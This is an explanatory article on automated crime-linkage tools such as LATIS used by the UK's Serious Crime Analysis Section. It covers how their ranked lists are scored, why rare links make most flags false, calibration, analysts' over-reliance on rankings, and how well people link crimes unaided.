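# Human control of automated crime-linkage suggestions: written reasons and over-reliance on ranked lists

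## What is crime linkage, and what does a ranking tool change?

Crime linkage is the practice of judging, from behaviour, place and time, whether the same person committed two or more crimes. Police use it mainly for rape, murder and other serious offences against strangers, where one offender may attack in several force areas without any single force seeing the whole series. Specialist analysts have traditionally searched for such series by hand, in databases that can now hold tens of thousands of cases. Researchers have since built software to do part of this search. It compares one offence with the others on file and lists them by a statistical model's estimate of how likely they are to be linked to it, with the most likely first. The analyst decides which suggestions to believe and explains the choice to the detective on the case. The open question about these tools is how well that decision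 works as a check on the software. Most of the evidence on this in crime linkage comes from LATIS, a tool built for the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA).

### Linking crimes without DNA

When DNA from two crime scenes matches, the link is close to certain and investigators don't need to study behaviour to link the crimes. But physical evidence is often missing or too poor to analyse, and laboratory work costs money and can leave long backlogs (Ewanation, Bennell and colleagues, 2023, *Receiver operating characteristic curves in the crime linkage context*). Behaviour, place and time are cheaper to record. An investigator usually knows roughly where and when the attack happened, how the offender approached the victim, and whether he wore gloves or gave a false name.

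Those details help only if someone compares them across force boundaries. *Computerized Crime Linkage Systems* (Bennell, Snook and colleagues, 2012) traces the first linkage database to the FBI, which set it up in 1985 to address what criminologists called "linkage blindness", where agencies held information on parts of the same series but didn't share it. In the UK, a review of the hunt for the Yorkshire Ripper, a serial murderer of the 1970s, showed the need for a national record of serious sexual offences. The Serious Crime Analysis Section (SCAS), now part of the NCA, grew out of that review. SCAS keeps its record in the Violent Crime Linkage Analysis System (ViCLAS), a Canadian database design that police also use in Belgium, France, Germany, New Zealand and several other countries.

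Linking crimes by behaviour assumes that offenders are consistent, meaning that a person does similar things from one crime to the next, and distinctive, meaning that other people who commit the same kind of crime behave differently. Both assumptions are needed. If a man always attacks after dark but so does nearly everyone else in the database, the analyst can't use that habit to link his crimes.

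In *Linking serial sexual offences*, Woodhams, Tonkin and colleagues (2019) ran the largest test of the two assumptions up to that time. They collected 3,364 sexual offences from police units in five countries, about three quarters of them from SCAS, and coded each for 166 yes-or-no behaviours. They then scored the similarity of every possible pair of crimes by dividing the number of behaviours present in both by the number present in at least one. Pairs by the same offender tended to be more alike. The AUC, which is the chance that a random linked pair scores above a random unlinked pair, was 0.86 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Adding one-offs, crimes not known to belong to a series, barely changed the figure.

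The figure fell to 0.79 for unsolved series linked by DNA. That sample was small, at 92 offences, but the drop makes sense. Police may catch some offenders partly because they behave distinctively, so tests on solved series could make the method look better than it is for offenders still at large, who are the ones analysts are looking for.

Bennell and Snook's review, seven years earlier, was much more critical. It found no compelling evidence for consistency and distinctiveness, or for three other things a linkage database needs: that staff code the crimes reliably, that the coded facts are true, and that analysts can spot a series when one is there. Its argument against consistency drew on personality research showing that behaviour depends on the situation as well as the person. For example, a rapist who prefers to talk to his victim may turn violent if she resists. Bennell also co-wrote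 the more favourable 2019 test, so the two papers are better read as successive stages of research than as opposing positions. Both assumptions now have decent support on average, but they still fail for some offenders, and an analyst looking at one pair of crimes cannot be sure whether this is one of those cases.

### How SCAS does it by hand

Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, put the UK database at around 37,000 cases. The unit wrote about 500 linkage reports a year as of 2020, according to the University of Birmingham's *Enhancing the use of crime linkage as an investigative tool*, a statement of the university's own research impact. The NCA describes the route from crime to report on two public pages, *Serious Crime Analysis Section* and *Crime Analyst*, and the 2026 study fills in the middle:

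1. A contact officer in the local force sends SCAS the case file of any offence that meets the unit's criteria.
2. A crime indexer at SCAS codes the file into ViCLAS.
3. An analyst picks up the case with the highest priority, which depends on the risk to the public, reads everything available and agrees the work with the investigating officer. This case is now the index offence, the one from which the search starts.
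4. The analyst interprets the offender's behaviour and lists what is salient: the things he did that he seems likely to do again.
5. The analyst searches ViCLAS for other crimes with those behaviours.
6. The analyst reads up on the crimes that come back and compares them with the index offence, also weighing how near they are in place and time. A common aid is a behavioural matrix, a table showing which behaviours the crimes share.
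7. The analyst sends the investigating officer a report on any similar offences and possible suspects, with justifications for raising them.

The search results depend heavily on which behaviours the analyst lists as salient. Suppose the index offender asked a woman for directions, gave a false name and took her phone. Searching for all three behaviours together will return a manageable number of cases, but will miss an earlier attack in which a passer-by interrupted him before he could take anything. If the analyst searches only for the request for directions, there may be more cases than anyone can read. Analysts have told researchers that they worry about the links their search tools miss. The work is also slow and requires reading one account of sexual violence after another.

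Coding is a weak point too. Bennell and colleagues describe an experiment in which ten Canadian officers coded the same case file for ViCLAS. When at least one officer in a pair recorded a detail as present, both did so only about 31% of the time. SCAS leaves the coding to specialist indexers, who may well do better. But if nobody coded a behaviour, neither a search nor a model trained on the same records can pick it up.

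### Where the ranked list enters

Researchers at Birmingham, Leicester and Imperial College London developed LATIS with SCAS. In early focus groups, the analysts asked for automated help. They also asked to see how the tool made its predictions and to keep making the decisions themselves.

The tool automates the search. The analyst names the index offence, and the model scores and ranks the other crimes against it, so nobody has to guess which behaviours the offender will repeat. LATIS also fills in the behavioural matrix, which analysts otherwise build themselves. The analyst still reads the case files, judges whether a link is real and writes the report. In Mykolas Romeris University's *Can artificial intelligence help catch serial criminals?* (2025), Jessica Woodhams, a forensic psychologist and former crime analyst who leads much of this research, says she hopes units like SCAS will get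 through more cases and reach investigators earlier.

A ranking tool also makes a less obvious change to the order of the work. When analysts search by hand, they have to form a view of the index offence first, because they build the search from it. With a ranked list, an analyst can have a set of candidates on screen, each with a number beside it, before forming any view. LATIS doesn't require analysts to work this way, but it makes it possible, and the model's ranking, rather than the analyst's judgement, determines which crimes a person reads.

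### What the analyst sees

Each row of the LATIS list is one candidate crime. It carries a score between 0 and 1, the model's estimate of the probability that the crime is linked to the index offence, and a horizontal bar of matching length. Beside the score are five coloured cells, one for each feature behind it:

- similarity of modus operandi (MO), the offender's way of committing the crime
- distance between the two locations
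- time elapsed between the two crimes
- difference in time of day
- difference in the victims' ages

A stronger colour means that the feature contributed more to the score. Two crimes with nearly equal scores can therefore look quite different. One may be near the top because the behaviour matches, and the other because it happened a few streets away in the same month. An analyst can also overlay a few candidates on a radar plot, a web-shaped chart with one spoke per feature.

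When Woodhams and colleagues tested the screen with analysts, they showed 20 candidates at a time because they were tracking eye movements and 20 rows fit on one display without scrolling. That number is not a fixed property of the tool, and the underlying lists can run to millions of rows. A short list is still realistic, since analysts had said that they normally look at a batch of the highest-ranked crimes.

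The behavioural matrix opens in a separate window. Its rows are the index offence and the chosen candidates, and its columns are behaviours, often several dozen and sometimes more than a hundred. A coloured cell means the behaviour was present. The matrix contains no prediction, so the developers offer it as a way to check the ranking. The check is partial, because the matrix and the model both depend on how someone coded the case. *Enhancing Binary Encoded Crime Linkage Analysis Using Siamese Network* (Zhan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which describes a neural network trained on ViCLAS data, explains that a zero in its version of the data covers both behaviour nobody observed and behaviour nobody recorded. If the same is true of blank cells in the matrix, an analyst who reads one as "he did not do this" may be wrong.

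### Is LATIS in use?

As far as the public record shows, LATIS is partly in use at SCAS. In the latest account, a July 2026 study, Woodhams and colleagues describe the tool as "deployed within" the NCA, and they watched six SCAS analysts use it on real crime series at the analysts' secure workplace. But they also call the screen a prototype and say that further versions are needed before wider operational deployment. SCAS's leadership has agreed a list of refinements that are still under development, including a repair to the radar plot, which displayed wrong data during the study. In late 2026, SCAS probably has a working version, but LATIS is not yet a settled part of every case. The NCA's public description of an analyst's job mentions database searches but no ranking tool. Zhan and colleagues list a trial of their network in audited operational settings as future work.

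### Other tools

SCAS is unusual in having specialists. Matt Tonkin, a criminologist at Leicester who works on LATIS, wrote in 2024 that many police analysts have no automated system for finding linked crimes, and that the systems others have are rarely based on good research.

There are exceptions, mostly for crimes more common than stranger rape. The New York City Police Department's Patternizr compares a burglary, robbery or theft with earlier ones and gives the analyst a ranked list of similar cases. New Zealand's police have a linkage tool based on the same body of research as LATIS. In a testimonial to the University of Birmingham, not an evaluation, they said it had influenced work on burglary, car theft, robbery and sexual offences and had led to successful prosecutions. In Britain, Eric Halford and Ian Gibson published a machine-learning tool for residential burglary in 2025, without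 a study of how analysts would use it.

The College of Policing's *An automated approach to crime linkage through administrative records for neighbourhood crimes* describes a Leicester doctorate with Thames Valley Police that runs from January 2024 to March 2031. The project aims to extend linkage to high-volume local crime, where the records are much messier than the curated data used in most research. It will first assess how well the force records MO, which seems the right place to start. The plan also includes evaluating costs and benefits. If tools like this spread, many of the people who read ranked lists will be general investigators and support staff with far less linkage training than the analysts at SCAS.

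### What mistakes cost

A wrong link joins crimes committed by different people. It sends detectives after a false series, and Woodhams and colleagues (2019) note that it can also make the public fear a serial offender who does not exist. For the victims, it can mean that police focus on the wrong man. A suspect in one of the crimes may be suspected of all of them. A wrong link can also affect a trial, because prosecutors in some countries have used linkage analysis to help prove guilt and to argue for heavier sentences.

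A false link can also help someone who is guilty. Thomas Ross Young, convicted of murder in Scotland, appealed with an analysis that tied the killing to other murders committed after he had gone to prison. If one man had committed them all, Young was innocent. Woodhams testified that behavioural linkage alone was not reliable enough to establish that the same man was responsible, and the court refused to admit the analysis. A prosecutor later said that her evidence had prevented "one of the largest miscarriages of justice in Scottish history". That is the winning side's description, but the case shows how much a single claimed link can matter.

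When investigators miss a link between crimes in a series, each team works with only part of the evidence, and the offender stays free for longer to attack someone else. Victims also lose the credibility that a similar account from a stranger can add to their own. An innocent suspect may lose evidence that pointed to another man.

A false link is easier to find than a missed one. SCAS sends a suggested link to an investigator, who can test it and perhaps rule it out. A link that nobody suggested goes untested, and it may come to light only if DNA or a confession later connects the crimes.

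Both kinds of mistake happened long before software existed, so a wrong answer from an analyst with a ranked list does not prove that the list caused it. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means following the tool when the available evidence should have led the analyst to disagree. For example, an analyst over-relies on the list by copying its top five crimes into a report in score order without opening case files that would have changed the selection. An analyst who agrees with a high score after reading the files is not over-relying on the list, even if the link later turns out to be false.

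Over-reliance takes two forms. A **commission error** is accepting a wrong suggestion because the tool made it. For example, the top-ranked crime might score 0.91, mainly because it happened near the index offence and in the same week. Its victim described a man in his sixties, but the victim of the index offence described a teenager. The analyst notices the discrepancy, assumes the score must reflect something they missed, and reports the link.

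An **omission error** occurs when an analyst misses a true link because the tool ranked it low or did not show it. For example, the offender who asks for directions and gives a false name attacks again four years later and 200 miles away, so the tool ranks his earlier attack 340th. The analyst reads the first 20 rows, finds nothing convincing, and closes the case as a one-off, although a search on the false name would have found the earlier attack in a minute.

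## How is the ranked list made, and how often is it right?

A linkage model pairs the index offence with each of the other crimes, scores each pair, and ranks the crimes by score. How often the top of the list is right depends partly on how well the scores separate linked pairs from unlinked ones, and partly on how rare linked pairs are. They are so rare that even a good model mostly flags unlinked pairs.

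### Scoring a pair with logistic regression

The usual method is logistic regression, which Judd, Tansell and colleagues (2025) call the standard one in statistical crime linkage. They add that police agencies have liked it for being simple and easy to interpret. It works like this:

1. Researchers take crimes whose offenders are known, form pairs from them and label each pair as linked or unlinked.
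2. They turn each pair into a few measurements. For behaviour this is often Jaccard's coefficient, the similarity score used in the five-country test. For place and time it is usually the distance between the crimes and the number of days between them. Burrell, Costello and Woodhams (2024), in *Methods used to link crimes using behaviour*, list these among the most common choices.
3. The software finds the weight for each measurement that best separates the linked pairs from the unlinked ones.
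4. For a new pair, it multiplies each measurement by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

With measurements $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and weights $b_0, \dots, b_k$, the score $p$ comes from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Suppose the total starts at −3 and the weights are +8 for behavioural similarity, −0.01 per kilometre and −0.001 per day. (These numbers are invented, but real ones have the same signs.) Two crimes with a similarity of 0.5, committed 10 km and 30 days apart, get a total of 0.87 and a score of 0.70. Two crimes with the same similarity, but committed 322 km and four years apart, get a total of about −3.7 and a score of 0.02.

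That is how the travelling offender at the end of the previous section can end up in 340th place even when the calculation works correctly. Most series cluster in place and time, so a model that penalises distance gets more pairs right overall, but it is worse at ranking offenders who move around or stop for years.

### Porter's Bayes factors

A simple similarity score gives a shared behaviour the same weight whether it is common or rare. Porter (2014), in *A Statistical Approach to Crime Linkage*, avoids this by scoring each pair of crimes with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if one person committed both crimes divided by its probability if two different people did. The numerator reflects how consistent an offender's behaviour is, and the denominator reflects how distinctive it is.

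Porter uses forced entry as an example. If half of all burglaries involve force, two unrelated burglaries will both involve it 25% of the time. If two burglaries by the same person both involve it 40% of the time, the Bayes factor is 40/25, or 1.6, which is hardly any evidence. If only 2% of burglaries involve a rarer habit, such as eating something from the victim's fridge, two unrelated burglaries will share it 0.04% of the time. If two by the same person share it 1% of the time, the Bayes factor is 25.

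The simplest way to combine several pieces of evidence is to multiply their Bayes factors, so a pair that shares both habits gets 1.6 × 25 = 40. This method, called the naive Bayes model, assumes that the behaviours are independent. They often aren't, and when they overlap the model can count the same evidence twice. Porter accepts that the assumption is probably false but notes that the model can still compete with more complicated ones. Logistic regression is another way to estimate the Bayes factor in this framework.

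Porter tested these models on break-ins recorded by police in Baltimore County. Naive Bayes found 82% of the linked pairs while wrongly flagging 5% of the unlinked ones. In a separate test closer to an analyst's work, a ranked list of 50 incidents contained between 77% and 89% of the other crimes in a burglar's series.

### The Siamese autoencoder

Zhan and colleagues trained a neural network to learn a measure of similarity. Their Siamese autoencoder has two identical halves, one for each crime in a pair. Each half reduces the 446 yes-or-no entries for its crime to 128 numbers and then to 8. Training moves the 8-number codes of linked crimes closer together and moves those of unlinked crimes apart until they are separated by a set distance, called the margin. The network must also rebuild the original 446 entries from the 8 numbers, which limits how much information is lost.

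The researchers added distance and elapsed time only at the rebuilding stage, because two numbers about place and time would have little influence among 446 about behaviour and context. But when the network scores a new pair, it uses only the 8-number codes, which it produces before that stage. Going by the paper's description, the distance between two crimes therefore doesn't affect their score, and geography affects it only through what the network learned from other pairs.

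On 11,970 solved cases from 1990 to 2021, the network's best AUC was 0.84, against 0.75 for logistic regression. Much of that gap may be because experts merged similar entries before the network's best run, so that "shopping mall car park" and "sports complex car park" both became "car park". The paper's results table gives no logistic regression result for the merged entries. On the unmerged ones, the network scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.75. On an earlier, simpler set of 1,482 crimes, logistic regression scored slightly higher than the network, at 0.86 to 0.85.

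Differences between methods are also small in other comparisons. In *Using offender crime scene behavior to link stranger sexual assaults*, Tonkin, Pakkanen and colleagues (2017) got an AUC of 0.87 from logistic regression, 0.88 from a classification tree (a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts pairs into groups) and 0.86 to 0.91 from three Bayesian methods. They recommended that linkage tools include several methods.

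### Which model is in LATIS?

Woodhams and colleagues (2026) attribute the tool's models to a 2025 paper by Matt Tonkin and others, *Building the Statistical Evidence Base for Crime Linkage Decision-Support Tools with Sexual Offences*. They cite Zhan and colleagues only for a check on demographic bias, so the Siamese network probably doesn't produce the ranked list.

The five weighted measurements on the screen also look much more like logistic regression, or a related method, than the Siamese network. One of the five coloured cells is for the difference in the victims' ages, which the Siamese network has no component for. The 8 numbers in the network's codes also have no individual meaning that a cell could display. But Woodhams and colleagues say only that LATIS uses machine-learning models trained on behavioural, temporal and geographical features, and don't name the algorithm.

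The network's results are therefore not LATIS's error rate, but they are the most detailed public evidence of how a model performs on recent SCAS cases. The base-rate calculation for rare links also applies to any model.

### Why a score of 0.74 may not mean 74%

A score of 0.74 beside a crime means roughly a three-in-four chance of a link only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 74 of every 100 pairs with that score are linked. A model can rank crimes well without being calibrated, but an analyst will naturally read the score as a probability either way.

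Zhan and colleagues' network is a clear example. It converts the distance $D$ between two crimes' codes into a score with the formula

$$S = e^{-D/\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{5}{1.5} \approx 3.33$$

Identical codes score 1, codes at a distance of 1 score 0.74, and codes at a distance of 5 score 0.22. Training pushes the codes of unlinked crimes apart only until they reach a distance of 5, called the margin. So a pair that is as far apart as training requires for unlinked crimes still scores 0.22, which looks like a 22% chance of a link.

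If the researchers had set $\beta$ to 10, the same distances would have scored 0.90 and 0.61, but the order of the list would have stayed the same. They chose $\beta$ to match the margin, not by counting how many pairs at each score were really linked. Without such a count, the score is only a measure of similarity on a convenient scale.

Logistic regression comes closer to producing real probabilities, but they hold only for data with the same share of linked pairs as the training data. Research samples tend to contain a far higher share of linked pairs than a live database. Chelsea Slater and colleagues, also working with SCAS data, compared 365 linked pairs with 29,281 unlinked ones, so about 1 pair in 81 was linked. In Zhan and colleagues' test on recent cases, 1 pair in 9,971 was linked. If a model perfectly calibrated on the first sample gave a pair a 91% probability of being linked,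 the same evidence would mean a probability of about 7.5% among the recent cases.

Woodhams and colleagues (2026) describe the LATIS score as a predicted probability but report no test of its calibration. The scores may be well calibrated, but until someone compares them with outcomes on SCAS's own caseload, an analyst can safely use them to decide what to read first and has much less reason to treat 0.91 as a 91% probability.

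### How strong does the evidence have to be?

Porter's method makes it easy to see what rarity does. The odds that two crimes are linked, after looking at the evidence, are

$$\text{odds after} = \text{Bayes factor} \times \text{odds before}$$

The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, the share of all compared pairs that are truly linked. A Bayes factor of 1,000 is strong evidence, meaning that the evidence is a thousand times more likely if one man committed both crimes than if two men did. But with the base rate of 1 in 9,971, the odds after the evidence are only 1,000 to 9,970, a probability of about 9%. The pair is still ten times more likely to be unlinked than linked. An even chance requires a Bayes factor of about 10,000, and a 90% chance about 90,000.

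These figures assume that the analyst knows nothing else about the index offence. The probability would be much higher if DNA had already shown that the offence belonged to a series with another crime somewhere in the same set. In the recent cases, a crime that belonged to a series had on average just over one partner among the 1,164 others. The base rate for such a crime is about 1 in 1,000, so a Bayes factor of 1,000 gives roughly a 50% chance of a link. The same evidence and the same place in the list can therefore mean a 9% or a 50% chance, depending on whether the offence is already known to belong to a series, which the ranking doesn't show.

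A pair with a 9% chance of being linked may still be worth following up. Porter's rule is to flag a pair when its Bayes factor exceeds the odds against a link, multiplied by the harm of a false link and divided by the harm of a missed one. If missing a link is ten times as bad as claiming a false one, the threshold here is 997, and the pair with a Bayes factor of 1,000 just exceeds it. An analyst could therefore be right to pass the pair on as a lead, although describing it as a probable link would be a serious mistake.

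### The test on recent cases

The base rate of 1 in 9,971 comes from Zhan and colleagues' hardest test. They trained their network on crimes up to 2021, then tested it on 1,165 solved cases from 2021 to 2025. Those cases make 678,030 possible pairs, of which 68 were linked. They ran six versions of the network, one on the original 446 entries and five on different expert groupings of those entries, which they call maps. This table gives their results, with shares and ratios calculated from their counts.

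| Version | AUC, 1990–2021 | AUC, 2021–2025 | Links found (of 68) | False positives | Share of pairs flagged | Flagged pairs per true link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original entries | 0.77 | 0.61 | 35 | 174,549 | 26% | 4,988 |
| Map 1 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 53 | 399,461 | 59% | 7,538 |
| Map 2 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 40 | 179,186 | 26% | 4,481 |
| Map 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 39 | 163,253 | 24% | 4,187 |
| Map 4 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 48 | 228,421 | 34% | 4,760 |
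| Map 5 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 29 | 97,013 | 14% | 3,346 |

Map 5 flagged the fewest pairs. It found 29 of the 68 links, a recall of 43%, along with 97,013 false positives. Only one flagged pair in 3,346 was truly linked, a precision of about 0.03%, which is still three times better than picking pairs at random. Map 1 found far more links, but it flagged well over half of all the pairs, and those it flagged were only about a third more likely to be linked than pairs picked at random.

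Map 5 also had the highest AUC on the older data but came fourth on the recent cases, while Map 4 went from last to first. An agency that chose Map 5 for its results on the older data would have missed the version that ranked the recent cases best. Some of this change is surely luck, because there were only 68 links. Even if the links were independent, which they aren't quite, Map 5's recall of 43% would be compatible with a true figure from about 31% to 54%.

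Zhan and colleagues conclude that the network can cut manual review by up to 80% while keeping more than half of the genuine links. No version in their table does both. Map 5 removes 86% of the pairs but loses more than half of the links. Of the versions that keep at least half, Map 3 comes closest, finding 57% of the links and removing 76% of the pairs. A stricter cut-off for Map 3 might come close to the claim, but they don't report one.

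The baseline for that saving is also odd, because no analyst reads all 678,030 pairs. The number of flags per search is a more sensible measure. Map 5 would flag about 167 of 1,164 candidates for an average index offence. At the same rate, it would flag around 5,300 in a 37,000-case database. No unit could read that many files for each case, so in practice an analyst has to work from the top of a ranked list and stop somewhere. The table doesn't show how many of the 68 links were near the top.

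A better model would help, but less than its reported accuracy suggests. A model that matched Porter's burglary result on these cases, with 82% recall and 5% of unlinked pairs wrongly flagged, would find 56 of the 68 links and produce about 33,900 false positives. About one in every 600 flagged pairs would be a true link.

### There is always a top row

Of the 1,165 recent cases, 1,049 were one-offs. So for nine out of ten index offences, none of the other crimes was known to have been committed by the same man. A ranking cannot show this, because some crime always comes first.

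If an analyst searched on each of the 1,165 cases and read the top 20 results every time, they would read 23,300 rows. Each of the 68 links can appear twice, once in the search on each of its two cases, so even a perfect model could fill only 136 of those rows with true links. More than 99% of the rows would be wrong, including the first row in at least 1,049 of the searches.

Scores could help here if a search on a one-off crime returned only low ones. But the scores would have to mean the same thing from one search to the next, which is the calibration problem again. The bar beside the first row is useful only if the analyst knows how long the bars usually are when there is no linked crime to find.

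Some one-offs are probably unrecognised members of a series. This matters less for pairs within this test, because all 1,165 cases were solved and police generally knew who the offenders were. It matters more in live work, where an apparent one-off from 2023 may belong with an unsolved attack from 2012. A search of the full SCAS database would also include older crimes that the test left out, with more true links to find and many more false ones.

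### How can 95 of the top 100 pairs be right?

The University of Leicester policy briefing *Tackling prolific offenders through crime linkage* reports that 95 of the 100 pairs the algorithm ranked highest were linked. That is a precision of 95%, compared with 0.03% for Map 5. The briefing was written by Tonkin, Woodhams, Dalal Alrajeh of Imperial College London and Mark Webb of the NCA.

Both figures can be correct, because they measure different things. Zhan and colleagues counted every pair above a chosen cut-off, which for Map 5 meant 97,042 pairs. The Leicester figure covers only the top 100 pairs. Any decent model will do best there, with pairs of crimes that share several rare behaviours or happened close together in place and time. A model could get 95 of its first 100 pairs right and still be wrong about most of the next 97,000.

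The samples must have been different too. Zhan and colleagues' recent cases contained only 68 linked pairs, so no model could have found 95 in them. Those pairs came from 116 series crimes, which means that most of the series had only two crimes. The briefing doesn't say how many crimes or links its own sample contained. If it included many long series, that alone would make the task easier, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of crimes. One offender with 15 crimes produces 105 linked pairs, so in principle a single very consistent offender could account for all 95.

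The briefing also doesn't report recall, the share of all linked pairs in the sample that appear in the top 100. The 95 linked pairs found there would be 95% of the total if the sample had 100 linked pairs, but only about 2% if it had 5,000.

LATIS shows an analyst candidates ranked for one index offence at a time, not the 100 best pairs in an entire dataset. For most index offences, even the best candidate would rank far below the top 100 pairs in the whole database. The most useful measures for SCAS would be how often a true link appears in the first 20 rows when the database contains one, and how high the top score tends to be when it doesn't. The 2026 study of LATIS can't provide the first figure, because Woodhams and colleagues chose each test series so that at least one linked crime would be in the top 20.

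AUC doesn't measure how often the list is right either. Woodhams and colleagues (2019) found an AUC of 0.86, which means that, on average, 14% of unlinked pairs score higher than a linked pair. In a database of 37,000 cases, about 5,200 unlinked crimes would rank above the linked one. This average overstates the problem because a few very hard links raise it, and many other links will rank much higher. The study also used behaviour alone, and adding place and time should improve the ranking. Still, a list can have an AUC that researchers call "excellent" and often leave the link off its first page.

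### Learning from offenders who got caught

All of these models learn from crimes already linked, mostly through DNA or a conviction, but SCAS needs to use them on offenders whom nobody has caught. The University of Birmingham's *Enhancing investigations with crime linkage* says that offenders still at large behave less consistently than those the police have caught. This fits the 2019 test, in which the AUC was lower for unsolved series, at 0.79. At that level, 21% of unlinked pairs outscore a linked one, up from 14%.

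Even 0.79 may be slightly too high for live cases, because police had DNA for every crime in that sample. Offenders who leave no DNA might be more careful or vary their behaviour more, and behavioural evidence matters most in their cases. Their crimes could also be easier to link if their precautions are distinctive. This is very hard to test because, without DNA or a conviction, nobody knows which crimes are linked.

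In a meta-analysis summarised for police readers by Darwin (2026) in *Research Brief*, Gauri Kelkar, Christopher Jones and Jessica Woodhams combined 206 model results from 29 studies. They judged 79% of the studies to be at high risk of selection bias, often because the samples contained only solved series or known serial offenders. They also found that models with a high AUC could still produce an unmanageable number of false leads.

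Models also get worse with time. The AUC of Map 5 fell from 0.84 on the older data to 0.66 on the recent cases, a far bigger change than switching model types usually makes. The rarity of links can't explain this, because AUC doesn't depend on the base rate. Zhan and colleagues point to changes in offending after the COVID-19 pandemic and recommend regular retraining. That is plausible, but another possible cause is that the recent links were of a different kind. Series in the older data lasted nearly eight years on average, while a test on cases from 2021 to 2025 can contain only crimes committed within a few years of each other. Retraining would not necessarily fix this difference.

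To check for demographic bias, the researchers compared the ages and professions of victims and suspects in crimes reported to SCAS with those in crimes that went into ViCLAS, and found no significant differences. This is a reasonable check on which cases enter the database, but it doesn't test whether the model ranks links equally well for different groups of victims. The recent test had 68 links, which would have been too few to tell.

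## How well do analysts link crimes without the tool?

The danger of over-relying on a ranked list depends partly on how well analysts link crimes without it, because deferring to the list does harm only where the analyst's judgement, alone or combined with the list, would have done better. Even a list that is wrong most of the time can be more accurate than the analyst using it.

An analyst can improve on the tool's judgments only by being right about some of the pairs it gets wrong, and average accuracy doesn't measure that. Suppose, in an invented example, that a tool judges 80 of 100 pairs correctly and an analyst judges only 70 correctly, but the analyst is right about 15 of the 20 pairs the tool gets wrong. The analyst would get 80 right by always deferring to the tool, 70 by ignoring it, and 95 by overruling it only on those 15 pairs. But if the analyst is also wrong about all 20 of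 the tool's mistakes, overruling it can only make the results worse. Studies of unaided linking have mostly measured average accuracy, and mostly for people who don't link crimes for a living.

### Students, police and a ruler

*Linkage Analysis in Cases of Serial Burglary* (Bennell, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2010) compared 40 Canadian undergraduates and 31 police professionals with a logistic regression model. Each participant worked through a booklet of 38 pairs of commercial burglaries from one large UK city, and eight of the pairs were linked. For each pair, the booklet showed the two locations on a map and gave the distance between them, the method of entry, the type of building and the property stolen. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how confident they were that the same offender had committed both burglaries, and how much they had relied on each piece of information.

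Everyone read beforehand that 20% of the pairs were linked. About half of each group also got very brief training, an instruction that the closer together two burglaries are, the more likely one person committed both.

| Group | AUC |
|---|---|
| Professionals, untrained | 0.64 |
| Students, untrained | 0.70 |
| Professionals, trained | 0.71 |
| Students, trained | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 |

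The students did better than the professionals, which the researchers had not expected. Training helped both groups, but neither did as well as the model. Neither group saw the model's output, so the experiment measures unaided judgement and doesn't test whether people defer to a tool.

The model was extremely simple. It used only the distance $d$ between the two burglaries:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.82 - 0.88d$$

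This puts the pairs in the same order as sorting them by distance, which anyone could have done from the numbers in the booklet. The participants did worse than the model even though they had all of its information and four more pieces. Earlier research on burglaries from the same area had found that entry method, type of building and stolen property did not help link them.

The formula was poorly calibrated for the booklet. It would give even two burglaries at the same address a score of just under 6%, although 21% of the booklet's pairs were linked. This didn't affect the model's AUC, but anyone reading its scores as probabilities would have dismissed every pair.

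Participants rated distance as the cue they relied on most, followed by the map. Students gave distance an average of 6.2 out of 10, and professionals gave it 5.5. However, Bennell and colleagues write that untrained participants paid significantly more attention to less useful cues such as stolen property, which is hard to reconcile with these ratings. Perhaps distance was the most important single cue, but the others together still made the participants' ordering less accurate. The ratings are weak evidence anyway, because people often can't tell what influenced their judgement.

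Some of the trained professionals rejected the instruction. One wrote, "I discounted distance in the main as burglars are very mobile". That was wrong for this city, though it may be true of burglars that professional had dealt with.

Participants also claimed too many links. It was not unusual for them to judge as many as half of the pairs to be linked, although they had just read that the true figure was 20%. Anyone who linked 19 of the 38 pairs must have been wrong about at least 11. In a live database, where linked pairs are far rarer, the same habit would produce many more false links.

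### Detectives and car-crime investigators

Two older studies asked people to sort crimes into series, which is closer to real linkage work than rating pairs. In a Finnish study from 2004, Santtila, Korpela and Häkkänen gave participants details of 30 car crimes, three by each of ten offenders. Bennell and colleagues report that the investigators found about half of the possible links. Sorting the crimes into threes at random would find about 7%.

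The investigators did better than people with no police background. Specialists in car crime were no more accurate than other investigators, including novices, but they used fewer details of the crimes to reach their decisions. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and when they linked crimes successfully, they tended to rely on where and when the crimes happened.

The other study is closer to the work of SCAS. In 1991, David Canter and colleagues gave 32 UK detectives descriptions of 12 sexual attacks by four offenders, again three each. Bennell and colleagues report in their 2012 review that the most common score was 3 of the 12 correct links, that one detective found none, and that the best three found 8. Sorting the descriptions at random into four groups of three would find about two on average. Some detectives clearly did much better than chance, but the typical one did not do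 much better.

None of these participants had specialist training in linkage analysis, except perhaps a few of the professionals in the burglary study. The 2012 review found no research on the accuracy of trained linkage analysts.

### Can the records support good judgement?

The review identified four unsupported assumptions: that analysts can link crimes, that the data are coded reliably, that the records are true, and that offenders behave consistently and distinctively. The last has gained support since then, but Davies and Woodhams point out in *The practice of crime linkage*, a 2019 literature review, that this is not direct evidence that linkage is useful in practice. Bennell and colleagues knew of no evaluation of whether the coded facts were true, and suggested checking the coding against solved cases.

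In a 2008 study of coding reliability, Martineau and Corey had 237 police officers code a short written case for ViCLAS. The officers agreed on 88% of the entries for a sexual assault and 79% for a homicide. But most of that agreement came from leaving the same boxes blank. When at least one officer in a pair marked an entry as present, both did so only 25% of the time for the sexual assault and 38% for the homicide.

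A common correction for this sort of inflated agreement is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two officers each tick 10% of the boxes. If they ticked at random, they would agree on 82% of the boxes, nearly all of them left blank by both. If they actually agreed on 88%, kappa would be only (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

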